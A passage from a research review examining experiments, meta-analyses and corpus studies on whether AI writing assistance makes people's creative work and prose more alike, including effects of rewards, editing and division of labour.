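Most of the experiments that found homogenisation limited what people could do with the AI. Doshi and Hauser's writers could only read story ideas, and people in the autocomplete studies could only accept, edit or ignore a continuation. Someone with an ordinary assistant can ask for a draft, reject it, explain what was wrong and rewrite the result, and each step could bring back some variety. Jo and Raghavan raise this objection and add a second one. Participants usually had little to gain from being original, so taking the first usable suggestion was a sensible way to finish a paid task. (Anderson and colleagues did ask for ideas that no one else would think of, but people can easily ignore a request.)

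Free use of an AI assistant doesn't always make work more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. Those with access to AI could use any tool, and everyone earned lottery tickets for good answers and good essays. The average similarity between essays was 0.788 without AI and 0.003 higher with it. But about 30% of the students with access didn't use it, and more of them asked it to explain concepts (56%) than to draft text (29%). All the students also had the same introductory reading, so their essays shared a source with or without AI. The trial is therefore better evidence about studying with a chatbot than about creative work.

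### Stories and camera pitches

Jo and Raghavan ran two experiments on creative writing. In the first, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, with five minutes to outline it without AI and 20 minutes to write. In the second, 400 people had nine minutes to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, using a list of facts such as its battery life and colours. Half the participants in each experiment wrote alone. The other half had an assistant running on GPT-5 mini beside the text editor. They had to send it at least one message, but they could ask for anything and didn't have to use its text.

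The researchers also randomly assigned one of two rewards. Some people read that they were competing with many others and that the most original entries would earn a bonus. The others could earn a bonus by meeting a rubric, which covered organisation and correct grammar for stories, and accurate information and clear communication for pitches. This made four groups of 50 story writers and four groups of 100 pitch writers. (Everyone in fact received the same fixed bonus, but they didn't know this while they were writing.)

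The two rewards differ in more than originality. The originality reward was scarce and depended on what other people wrote, while anyone who met the standard could earn the rubric reward. Everyone wrote for one of the two rewards, so a difference between the groups could mean that the originality reward made texts less alike, that the rubric made them more alike, or both.

### From the first draft to the final text

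When people could use the assistant as they liked, most asked for a complete draft (91% of the story writers with AI and 83% of the pitch writers). The first drafts were very similar. Many stories opened with "I woke up in" or with the narrator's name and a description of their character. The instructions asked for a first-person story set within a single day, which may have encouraged these openings.

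People then changed these drafts a great deal. On average, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final AI-assisted texts were on embedding measures, and 36% more similar on word-based measures. Jo and Raghavan also calculated how much of the drafts' extra similarity survived:

share kept = (similarity of final texts − similarity of unaided texts) ÷ (similarity of first drafts − similarity of unaided texts)

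The table uses one widely used embedding model. For stories written for the quality reward, the share is 0.062 ÷ 0.196, or 32%.

| Similarity above that of unaided texts | First AI drafts | Final texts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, quality reward | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Stories, originality reward | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Pitches, quality reward | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
| Pitches, originality reward | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

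The shares have margins of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Even so, measuring only the AI's drafts would greatly overestimate how alike the submitted texts were.

Editing reduced the similarity but didn't remove it. The researchers compared AI-assisted with unaided texts on seven embedding measures, under both rewards and in both experiments, for a total of 28 tests. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of them: 12 of the 14 tests under the quality reward and 7 of the 14 under the originality reward. The 19 results aren't independent, because the tests reuse the same texts and the measures overlap, but they show that the finding doesn't depend on one unusual embedding model.

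The final AI-assisted stories were no more alike than the unaided ones on word-based measures. Story writers seem to have varied wording more successfully than plot or style. The pitches remained more alike on some word-based measures too, perhaps because 125 words about the same camera leave less room for different phrasing.

### What the originality reward changed

Among people with AI, those competing on originality wrote significantly more varied pitches on six of the seven embedding measures. Stories were also more varied on five of the seven, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The story groups were half the size of the pitch groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

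On the measure in the table, AI made pitches more alike by 0.117 under the quality reward and by 0.030 under the originality reward. That is a 74% smaller effect, with a margin of error of 35 percentage points either way. On a measure designed to capture style, the effect was only 8% smaller, and there may have been no reduction.

The rubric for pitches probably contributed to the contrast, since it rewarded people for including the same product facts. Pitches written without AI were also more varied on three of the seven measures when people were rewarded for originality. An exploratory test suggests that this reward had a larger effect on people with AI than on people without it, but the difference was significant only for pitches, and on only three measures.

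The reward seems to have changed what people did with the AI's text more than the text itself. First drafts were about equally alike under both rewards. In the story experiment, the two AI groups began to diverge after about 12 minutes, when many people had moved from requesting drafts to editing them. Story writers competing on originality spent up to 50% longer composing prompts, without a matching gain in diversity. Pitch writers put little extra effort into prompts but gained much more diversity, probably mostly from their own editing.

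### Measuring adoption

To measure how much of each text came from the AI, Jo and Raghavan looked for sequences of words that the two had in common:

adoption = sequences that came from the AI ÷ all sequences in the finished text

They used ten-word sequences for stories and three-word sequences for pitches. They didn't count a sequence as the AI's if the writer had already used it in the request the AI was answering.

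In an invented example, a writer submits "a small camera that remembers your summers", which contains five three-word sequences. The AI had offered "a camera that remembers your summers". The two share "camera that remembers", "that remembers your" and "remembers your summers", so adoption is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If the writer's request had included "remembers your summers", adoption would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. This method misses paraphrases, but a version based on embeddings gave very similar results.

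Most people kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little. Median adoption for pitches was 0.87 under the quality reward and 0.67 under the originality reward. The half of story writers who adopted less wrote stories about as varied as unaided ones on most measures, while the other half's stories were clearly more alike. The contrast was weaker for pitches, partly because adoption was so high that someone who took most of a pitch from the AI could still count as a low adopter.

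These comparisons are only descriptive, so they don't show that people would preserve diversity if they copied less. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI and the type of reward, but writers decided how much of the AI's text to keep. Someone with an unusual plot in mind may reject the AI's draft because it doesn't fit, and would have written an unusual story anyway. One participant, a novelist, objected to using AI in creative writing at all. The reward also influenced who became a low adopter, so low adopters under the two rewards may be different kinds of people. A causal test would randomly assign limits on how much of the AI's text people could keep.

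The same caution applies to experience. High adopters reported more practice at writing with AI than low adopters (1.84 against 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the story experiment). They may have learned to trust the assistant but not how to get original work from it, or they may have used it for another purpose, such as saving time.

Keeping most of the assistant's draft didn't necessarily weaken people's sense of authorship. Those who did so often said they were in control and had refined the text and given it their own voice.

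### The cost in quality

Texts written under the originality reward had somewhat lower technical quality, both with and without AI. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the texts on the rubric's two parts, for a maximum total of 8. Its total was within one point of a human annotator's for 39 of 40 sampled stories. AI help raised the scores under both rewards.

Weaker writing doesn't fully explain the extra diversity. When Jo and Raghavan compared AI-assisted pitches with the same quality score, those written for the originality reward were more varied at every score from 5 to 8. The same was true of stories with scores of 5 and 7, the two largest groups. Since the reward also affected quality, this comparison is descriptive too.

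The rubric measures only part of what readers value. A pitch that left out the battery life to make room for an anecdote could lose points even if it was memorable. The scoring also excluded creativity by design, and nobody rated how original each text was. The experiments are therefore evidence that a reward can increase collective diversity, but not that readers would find any single piece more original.

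### Rewards outside the laboratory

Competition might produce similar rewards without researchers' help. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) used a mathematical model of competing producers to argue that markets will favour AI models with varied output, because producers gain customers or attention by being different, and that homogenisation is therefore unlikely to last in competitive markets. Raghavan tested the mathematical model with Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct, unique answers, but the players were language models, and human writers may not notice that their work resembles everyone else's.

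College admissions are a real competition in which applicants have good reason to stand out. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found that most applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, even though the rules forbade it. These applicants were less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who didn't use AI. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they rated essays lower when they believed AI had written them.

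People may therefore use AI text even when competing for a valuable prize. Applicants may not know about the penalty, or may expect officers to believe they wrote the essays themselves. The officers' lower ratings could reflect disapproval of AI as well as boredom with familiar essays, so the penalty isn't direct evidence that officers reward originality.

Relying less on AI also doesn't necessarily improve results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of bonus in a decision task where people received AI advice. Both made people rely on the advice less, but only bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was most valuable improved the results.

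### One person in a chain of AI agents

Jo and Raghavan's participants were responsible for the whole text. AI agents can now handle most of the writing process, leaving a person with a single task. Li and colleagues tested which task that should be.

Each story in the experiment passed through six steps: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. Contributors saw the writing prompt and the previous contributor's work, and tried to make the story as creative as possible. In some chains, different people did all six steps, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. In the remaining four conditions, people took one role and the AI did the rest. The final data cover 333 participants and 427 stories, counting the draft and both revisions as separate stories.

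Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7, without knowing who or what had written them. A story's diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to other stories written for the same prompt in the same condition. The table's figures for chains with one human role are for the final version.

| Who did the work | Creativity (1–7) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People throughout | 4.35 | 0.53 |
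| AI throughout | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| Person plans, AI does the rest | about 5.0 | 0.36 |
| Person writes the draft, AI does the rest | near the all-AI level | 0.28 |
| Person reviews, AI does the rest | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| Person revises, AI does the rest | 4.54 | 0.40 |

(The creativity figure for planning is a rough calculation from the researchers' comparison of the roles under different priorities. In one sentence the paper attributes the diversity of 0.40 to reviewing, but its other results make clear that the figure belongs to revising.)

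Human planning closed about half the gap in diversity between the all-AI and all-human stories. Human revising closed slightly more, but the average creativity rating was lower. The best role therefore depends on how much one values diversity. In the researchers' calculation, planning scored highest when diversity had between about 20% and 50% of the weight and creativity had the rest. Revising scored highest above that range, and reviewing scored highest below it.

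The differences in diversity are much better established than those in creativity. The all-human condition had only 21 complete chains, and the others had 22 to 24 each. After correction for multiple comparisons, stories from human plans weren't significantly less creative than all-AI stories or significantly more creative than all-human ones. The apparent loss of creativity from human revising wasn't significant either. Human planning looks like the best compromise, but the experiment was too small to establish that it preserves the AI's high ratings.

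The number of human contributions also differed between chains. Reviewing and revising each happened twice, so those chains had two, while the planning and writing chains had one. This makes the planning result more impressive and the reviewing result more disappointing.

### Why plans survived and comments didn't

A plan can set the characters, conflict and ending before the AI writes anything. The AI agents then tended to keep what they received. In the all-AI chains, about 44% of the classified changes were rewording and about 10% added detail. People removed story elements (14% of their changes) or transformed them (8%) more often than the AI agents did. Another language model classified the changes, and only for the all-human and all-AI chains, so the results support the explanation but don't test it directly.

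The results for human drafts support the same conclusion. At the draft stage, stories drafted by people were about as varied as stories from human plans. After two rounds of AI review and revision, the human drafts had lost 0.08 points of diversity and the stories from human plans 0.04. The people who wrote drafts worked from an AI plan, so more of the variety in their drafts may have been in the wording and details, which later AI revisions could easily remove.

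At every stage, stories from the chains with human reviewers were about as alike as those from the all-AI chains. Reviewers could comment on a story but couldn't change it, and the researchers say the AI revisers used little of the advice. The comments may have improved individual stories. Stories from the chains with human reviewers had the highest average rating for creativity, though it was not significantly higher than that of the all-AI stories. A person who checks AI-written stories may catch faults in each one without making the collection more varied.

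Reviewers enjoyed their task less than writers did but felt they had contributed about as much. As with Jo and Raghavan's high adopters, people's sense of their own contribution was a poor indicator of whether they had made the pool more varied.

The choice of model and settings probably exaggerated the gap between people and AI. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, with a fairly low temperature and the same random seed throughout, which makes outputs more predictable. For example, two all-AI stories about a conscious machine both included a researcher who treated the machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. When Li and colleagues reran the all-AI chains with a higher temperature and new seeds, the stories became more varied but were still less varied than the human ones. They didn't rerun the mixed chains, so the benefit of human planning might be smaller with more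 varied AI output.

The researchers also removed some human stories about a dragon and a world without pain. Several people had submitted much the same off-topic story, and the researchers suspected it came from an outside source. Removing these stories was reasonable, but it also raises the measured diversity of human work.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern. People, AI agents or a mixture of both rewrote one another's stories over many rounds. The AI-only groups began with the most varied stories but became less varied, while the mixed groups became more varied and ended with more variety than the AI-only groups. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, attribute this to people preserving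 what they receive while models discard it for something new.

Li and colleagues found almost the reverse, with AI agents preserving story elements and people removing them. The tasks may explain the conflict. Contributors in the earlier experiment chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. In the later one, contributors revised a story in response to comments while keeping to a fixed prompt. If this difference explains the results, whether people or models preserve material depends on the task, and the best role for a person may change with the instructions.

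### Who makes the final piece

A much larger study also varied the division of labour. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked 450 people for one-sentence hypotheses, for example about why stars might be disappearing from the sky. Another 1,800 people wrote stories of three to five sentences that included three given words. Some worked alone. Others supplied ideas for the AI to write up, wrote up the AI's ideas themselves, drafted something for the AI to finish, or finished the AI's draft.

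When everyone used the same model, diversity was generally higher if people wrote the final piece. People who wrote from the AI's ideas produced hypotheses that were more varied than unaided ones, and stories that were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the final piece, diversity was lower on both tasks. But human raters rated human drafts finished by the AI higher in quality than AI drafts finished by people. Having the AI write the final version may therefore improve each piece while making the pieces more alike.

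This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' case for human planning, but in their experiment too, the most varied stories came from chains in which people made the final changes. Human planning did best only when creativity was considered along with variety. Their planners also wrote at least 60 words, often about characters and conflict, which gives an AI writer much more to preserve than a short idea does.

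The results also differ from Doshi and Hauser's, whose AI ideas made human-written stories more alike. Their AI suggested three-sentence plots, while the AI in the newer study suggested phrases of three to five words, and people could ask for new ones at any time. Shorter ideas may have left more for each writer to invent, as Anderson and colleagues had suggested, but no one has compared the two formats directly.

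Some of the paper's results come from what people made, while others come from AI output or calculations.

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Diversity of unaided and jointly made pieces | Pieces by participants, about 50 per task and setting |
| Diversity when users copy the AI's answer | AI output, with no participants |
| Quality | Human ratings, usually one per piece |
| Diversity at different levels of AI use | Simulation that mixes pieces from separate groups |
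| Predictions for new settings | Equations fitted to the simulated mixtures |

### How many people use the AI

Nguyen and colleagues call the share of people who use the AI its "adoption rate". *Uptake* is a clearer name for it here, since adoption already has another meaning. If x is the uptake, the diversity of the whole pool follows from three averages:

pool diversity = (1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

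D(unaided) is the average difference between two unaided pieces, D(AI) is the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and D(between) is the average difference between an unaided piece and an AI-assisted one. Each multiplier is the chance of drawing that kind of pair at random.

In an invented example, the three averages are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Uptake | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
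|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool diversity | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.30 |

Diversity rises at first because the AI-assisted pieces differ from the unaided ones, then falls as similar AI-assisted pieces make up more of the pool. Several curves in the study also peaked at a middle level of uptake. A small group of users may therefore add variety to a pool even if their pieces are all alike, and an experiment that gives AI to everyone in one group can't detect this.

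These curves were simulated from people's work rather than observed in a population taking up AI. Nguyen and colleagues checked the method by letting new participants decide whether to accept help from GPT-5.4 with the hypothesis task. Between 50% and 67% accepted, depending on the kind of help. On a scale where 1 is the diversity without AI, the diversity of the resulting pools was within 0.03 of the simulated values. Quality was lower than in the simulation in all three settings, perhaps because people who accept help differ from those who decline it.

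The check supports the method for short, separate tasks. The formula also assumes that unaided writers work the same way whatever others do. In a real population, they might read AI-assisted work and imitate it, or deliberately avoid it.

The fitted equations predicted diversity in settings that were not used to fit them. The average error was 0.016 when the equation included information about the AI's output and its influence on users, compared with 0.031 when it used little more than uptake. All the settings involved the same two kinds of task, so the predictions may not carry over to novels or advertising campaigns.

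### Mixing models and personas

Switching from one model to a mixture had its largest effect when the AI did all the work. The mixture used many personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington, and five models from different developers. In a separate check, three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses, grouping those that expressed much the same idea.

| Source of the hypotheses | Average number of different ideas in 20 |
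|---|---|
| People without AI | 7.5 |
| One model, copied | 1.8 |
| Mixed models and personas, copied | 7.2 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from the mixture | 8.5 |

These counts are easier to interpret than similarity scores, and they agreed closely with the main study's embedding measure (a correlation of 0.98 across ten sets). But they cover only two tasks, and the answers copied from the single model were so repetitive that they probably account for much of the correlation.

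In the main study, the mixture raised the diversity of copied work by 0.44 for hypotheses and 0.46 for stories, again as a share of the unaided level. Personas and the use of several models each accounted for part of the gain. When people took part, the gains were much smaller, at most 0.14 for hypotheses and 0.18 for stories. The main study found no gain for hypotheses that people wrote from the AI's ideas (a change of −0.02).

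Wan and Kalman found evidence that varied personas can prevent homogenisation, and Nguyen and colleagues add to it by testing uniform and varied AI help within one project. But they recruited the varied-help group later instead of assigning people to groups at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the smaller gains. For designers, varied help looks most useful where people tend to accept the AI's answer as it stands, since people who write the final piece themselves already supply much of the variety.

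## Pooled results and published texts, 2025–2026

Few experiments on AI help are large enough to measure homogenisation precisely, and estimates of its size vary between studies. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies use different scales, it converts each result into a *standardised effect size*, such as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference relative to the typical spread of the scores.

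### Two estimates of the loss of diversity

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the larger of two such analyses, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as *d* = 0.33, which is small but statistically significant. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to the others in its group than about 63% of unaided pieces are to theirs.

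Pooling can exaggerate an effect if studies that find no effect go unpublished. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude that this *publication bias* doesn't explain their result, which also remained when they varied the analysis. Tests for publication bias often miss moderate bias in a pool of 19 studies, so the pooled effect could still be somewhat exaggerated.

The effect was stronger when people had a defined problem to solve, such as how to improve public transport, than in open exercises such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. The researchers found no strong evidence that the effect in writing or visual art differed from that in the open exercises, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. One plausible reason for the stronger effect with defined problems is that they give everyone a ready-made request to send to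 the AI. Most of Anderson and colleagues' participants, for example, pasted the question into the chat. But tasks were not randomly assigned across these studies, so those with defined problems may also have used different models, participants or measures.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, with an effect of 0.86 (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). Their review covers 28 studies and 8,214 participants, but most of the studies compare the creativity of people and AI. The diversity estimate comes from only four studies, with 1,017 participants.

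| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the review | 28 | 19 |
| Studies behind the diversity estimate | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes for diversity | 6 | 61 |
| Size of the loss of diversity | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Publication bias in the diversity results | Not tested (too few studies) | Doesn't explain the result |

The six results in the smaller pool also differ widely. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new experiment of this kind could be anywhere from a loss of about 2.5 to a gain of about 0.8. Their average therefore depends heavily on which studies are included.

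One of the four studies probably doesn't belong in the pooled estimate, because it compares short stories by people with stories by 60 language models. It therefore measures what AI writes alone, not what people write with its help. Separately, Holzner and colleagues flagged one of the six results as an outlier. Without it, the estimate falls to 0.66 (0.40 to 0.91) and the remaining results are much more consistent.

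AI working alone tends to produce a narrow range of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas by students and by GPT-4, then reanalysed data from three earlier studies. The AI's ideas were less diverse every time, by margins that ranged from small to very large. Newer models produced more diverse ideas, but still less diverse than people's. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, or giving a model varied personas and constraints, brought diversity almost up to the human level. A meta-analysis that mixes AI-written with AI-assisted work will therefore tend to overstate how much AI help makes people's work alike, especially if the models are old.

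Differences in which studies qualified may explain some of the remaining gap. Holzner and colleagues searched for titles that included "creative", "creativity", "idea" or "ideation", which would miss Padmakumar and He's essay experiment and the autocomplete study by Agarwal and colleagues. They also required separate groups of people with and without AI, which rules out experiments in which everyone tried both. Their search ended in May 2025, while de Rooij and Biskjaer's continued into early 2026.

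The two teams' results may also depend on how the original researchers calculated similarity. For example, if average similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and the similarities of individual pairs of texts have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.3. But if the researchers first average each text's similarity to all the others, those averages vary less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the same texts give an effect size of 0.6. Standardised results are in the same units only if the standard deviation is calculated from the same kind of measurement in each study.

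For these reasons, 0.33 is the better estimate for people working with AI. But it averages many kinds of help, so it can't predict the effect of a particular tool.

With AI help, individual pieces tend to be rated higher and the pieces as a group tend to be more alike. Holzner and colleagues estimate the gain in individual creativity at 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53). *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, reports a gain of 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81), with signs of possible publication bias. In both analyses, people without expertise gained the most, as less creative writers did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

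### When ChatGPT is taken away

If the AI's ideas or habits stay with people after they stop using it, their unaided work might become more alike too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students over a week, with another task on Day 30. On most days, students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object and unlimited time to solve a product problem, such as adding new functions to virtual reality glasses.

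Everyone worked alone on Day 1. From Day 2 to Day 6, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone again on Day 7 and on Day 30, when the only task was to list uses for a sponge.

| Average similarity of answers to the uses task | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on Days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
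| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students' answers were clearly more alike while they had ChatGPT. Without it, the gap in similarity between the groups was about a quarter of its earlier size on Day 7 and a little under half on Day 30. On the product problem, the gap on Day 7 was only 0.02.

Liu and colleagues conclude that homogeneity persists, but their evidence comes mainly from one three-minute task on Day 30. They also mapped the answers to see how widely each group's were spread. The paper describes the narrowing as continuing, but on Day 7 the former ChatGPT users' answers to the uses task were spread as widely as the other group's. It is hard to see why a lingering influence would be weaker one day after ChatGPT use ended than 24 days after. Chance is one possible explanation for this pattern.

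The reported p-value for Day 30 (0.001 or less) doesn't rule that out. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, and the researchers describe no adjustment for each person appearing in 30 of them. Former ChatGPT users also listed more kinds of use for the sponge (5.4 on average, versus 4.3). If the software compared whole lists, the longer ones may have overlapped more because they included more of the obvious uses.

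The other half of the paper's conclusion, that creativity reverts to its earlier level, is broadly right, with some exceptions. While students had ChatGPT, their ideas scored much higher for novelty and usefulness. On Day 7, most differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant, but former users' product solutions still scored higher for usefulness (p = 0.021). One table also shows an advantage in novelty on Day 30 (p = 0.038), which contradicts the paper's text.

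Later work doesn't include a direct replication. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), researchers randomly assigned people to get complete answers from a language model, coach-like guidance or no help, and then had everyone work without assistance. They worry that help may leave people less creative on their own. This concern is separate from homogeneity, since people can do worse without becoming more alike, and it fits poorly with the small leftover advantages in Liu and colleagues' data.

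De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled the studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and found that some homogenisation carried over. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies. AI's influence on opinions may last too. 刘 reports that in experiments by Naaman's group, an autocomplete assistant with a hidden slant still influenced people's views in a survey weeks later. This makes a lasting effect on ideas more believable, but a shift in opinion isn't itself homogenisation.

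### Published writing since ChatGPT

Laboratory studies last minutes or days, and volunteers have little reason to care about the result. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for homogenisation in writing that people had chosen to publish. The paper, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts and combines an observational study of trends with experiments in which language models rewrote people's texts.

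For the observational study, the researchers collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science preprints. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which stop in November 2023. The researchers scored each text for *writing complexity*, based on features such as vocabulary, and then tracked the variance of these scores from month to month.

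A fall in this variance means that texts have become more alike in how complex their language is. It doesn't show whether their stories or arguments have also become more alike.

The researchers fitted a trend to the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then checked for a jump at the release and a change in slope afterwards. They also estimated the share of AI-written texts each month using Binoculars, a detector that looks for text that language models can predict unusually well. They used a Granger test to check whether past values of that share helped predict the variance better than the variance's own past values alone.

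| | Before ChatGPT | At its release | Slope afterwards | Did the AI share help predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Turned downwards | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Preprint abstracts | Already falling | No clear jump | Fell faster | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Turned downwards (p = 0.049) | Not clearly (p = 0.114) |

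All three collections became less varied after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect if AI were making prose more uniform. But AI is a weaker explanation for the drop in local news, the only sudden one, because few reporters can have been using ChatGPT in the month it came out. A change at Patch itself, such as different contributors or editing, might explain it. The researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected news writing from AI's influence, which makes the drop more puzzling.

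Abstracts of preprints on language and computer vision were becoming more uniform well before ChatGPT. The researchers estimate that this earlier trend accounts for over a third of the rate at which variance fell afterwards. AI could account for the rest, but the field was also changing. Language models became a far more common research subject, and new authors may have learned from the same well-known papers.

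The Reddit result depends on a Granger test that uses the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimates about 40 coefficients from only 63 usable months. A model that flexible can find patterns in noise. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the long delay reflects slower adoption of AI on Reddit. But the AI share already measures adoption, so slow uptake wouldn't explain why variance changes many months after the share does. The Patch test has even less data per coefficient, so its failure to find a link isn't good evidence that there was none.

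Other changes could have affected both the AI share and the variance. Different people may have joined the writing forum, or moderators may have changed what they removed. The researchers had no comparable community without access to ChatGPT, so they could not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes after 2022. The detector is a smaller concern because it wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts in tests, but its reliability on text that people and AI wrote together is unknown.

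Observational evidence from other sources shows a similar pattern. 刘 describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their articles became more alike in content and style. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant loss of diversity in real-world comparisons too, including essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These studies make it less likely that a coincidence on one website fully explains the pattern, though general changes since 2022 could have affected all the results.

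### What models do to existing text

The rewriting experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares each text with an edited version of itself. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 to edit each one, for example by rephrasing it or correcting its syntax and grammar. The table shows the change in the variance of writing complexity, calculated from the published figures.

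| | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Ten of the 12 changes in the table are statistically significant reductions in variance, which the paper summarises as 21–50%. The exceptions are the smallest fall, for stories that Gemini Pro rephrased, and the increase for abstracts whose grammar Llama 3 corrected. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 21–50% fall means the typical distance from the average shrank by only about 11–29%.

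This is strong evidence that these models made the complexity of existing prose more uniform. It doesn't show how much published writing has changed, because no writer chose what to send or which edits to accept. The same was true of the 1,375 student essays. Writers may ask for help with only one awkward paragraph. They may also use much newer models, which could edit more lightly or more thoroughly.

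Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the research, states that language models are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The experiment supports this claim for the texts that the models edited, but the trends on Reddit and elsewhere don't show on their own that AI was responsible.

Editing also removed some signs of who had written a text. In a further experiment, the researchers trained software to guess authors' traits, such as age, gender, personality and political party, from their original writing. Its guesses were less accurate once language models had edited the texts. Accuracy fell most for age group, from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.24 expected by chance. The software also became more likely to classify authors as older, as men and as Democrats.

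But the software was trained only on unedited texts, so it might have missed clues that editing changed without destroying. Some of the links that the researchers describe as lost barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and the use of pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant, but a drop that small doesn't show that editing weakened it.

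Most experiments in which AI supplies ideas suggest a different danger, that people will write the same things in different words. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. To test this, they compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after AI tools became available. Their proposal can be reconciled with the rewriting results, because a model that edits a finished story has to keep its plot, whereas one that helps an applicant decide what to write about can influence the idea itself. Texts can also differ in vocabulary and still have sentences of similar complexity.

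### Does culture resist sameness?

Some researchers doubt that these pressures will keep making culture more uniform. In Liu's article, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, compares AI with globalisation. He argues that although the number of languages has fallen, new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. A broad measure of diversity can therefore fall while diversity grows in places the measure misses.

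People's wish to be different could also keep writing from becoming more alike. According to the same article, this wish is especially strong when people fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's, and a growing number now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. The article gives no figures for how many people do this or whether their writing becomes more varied. Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* mentions writers who have kept distinctive styles, perhaps because they value authenticity over efficiency. But those writers may use AI less or have had stronger styles to begin with, so their example doesn't show that people who rely on AI can resist its influence.

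The best experimental support comes from Jo and Raghavan, whose participants submitted more varied camera pitches when they were competing to be original. People can evidently move away from an AI's draft when they have a reason to. Avoiding AI-sounding phrases is a weaker remedy, because it changes the wording and may leave the idea unchanged. If everyone drops the same words, their vocabularies could even change in the same direction. Writers also have to recognise what is common before they can avoid it, and most participants in Khan and Wester's study misread a map designed to show them what was common.

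*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that when AI makes knowledge within specialised fields more uniform, it also turns that knowledge into consistent modules. People can then combine these modules across fields, which can create variety. For example, a biologist who can read engineering ideas in a familiar format might find a use for one that no engineer would have considered. According to the theory, this depends on how people engage with the technology. The theory would gain support if people who use AI combined fields in unusual ways more often, even as work within each field grew more alike.

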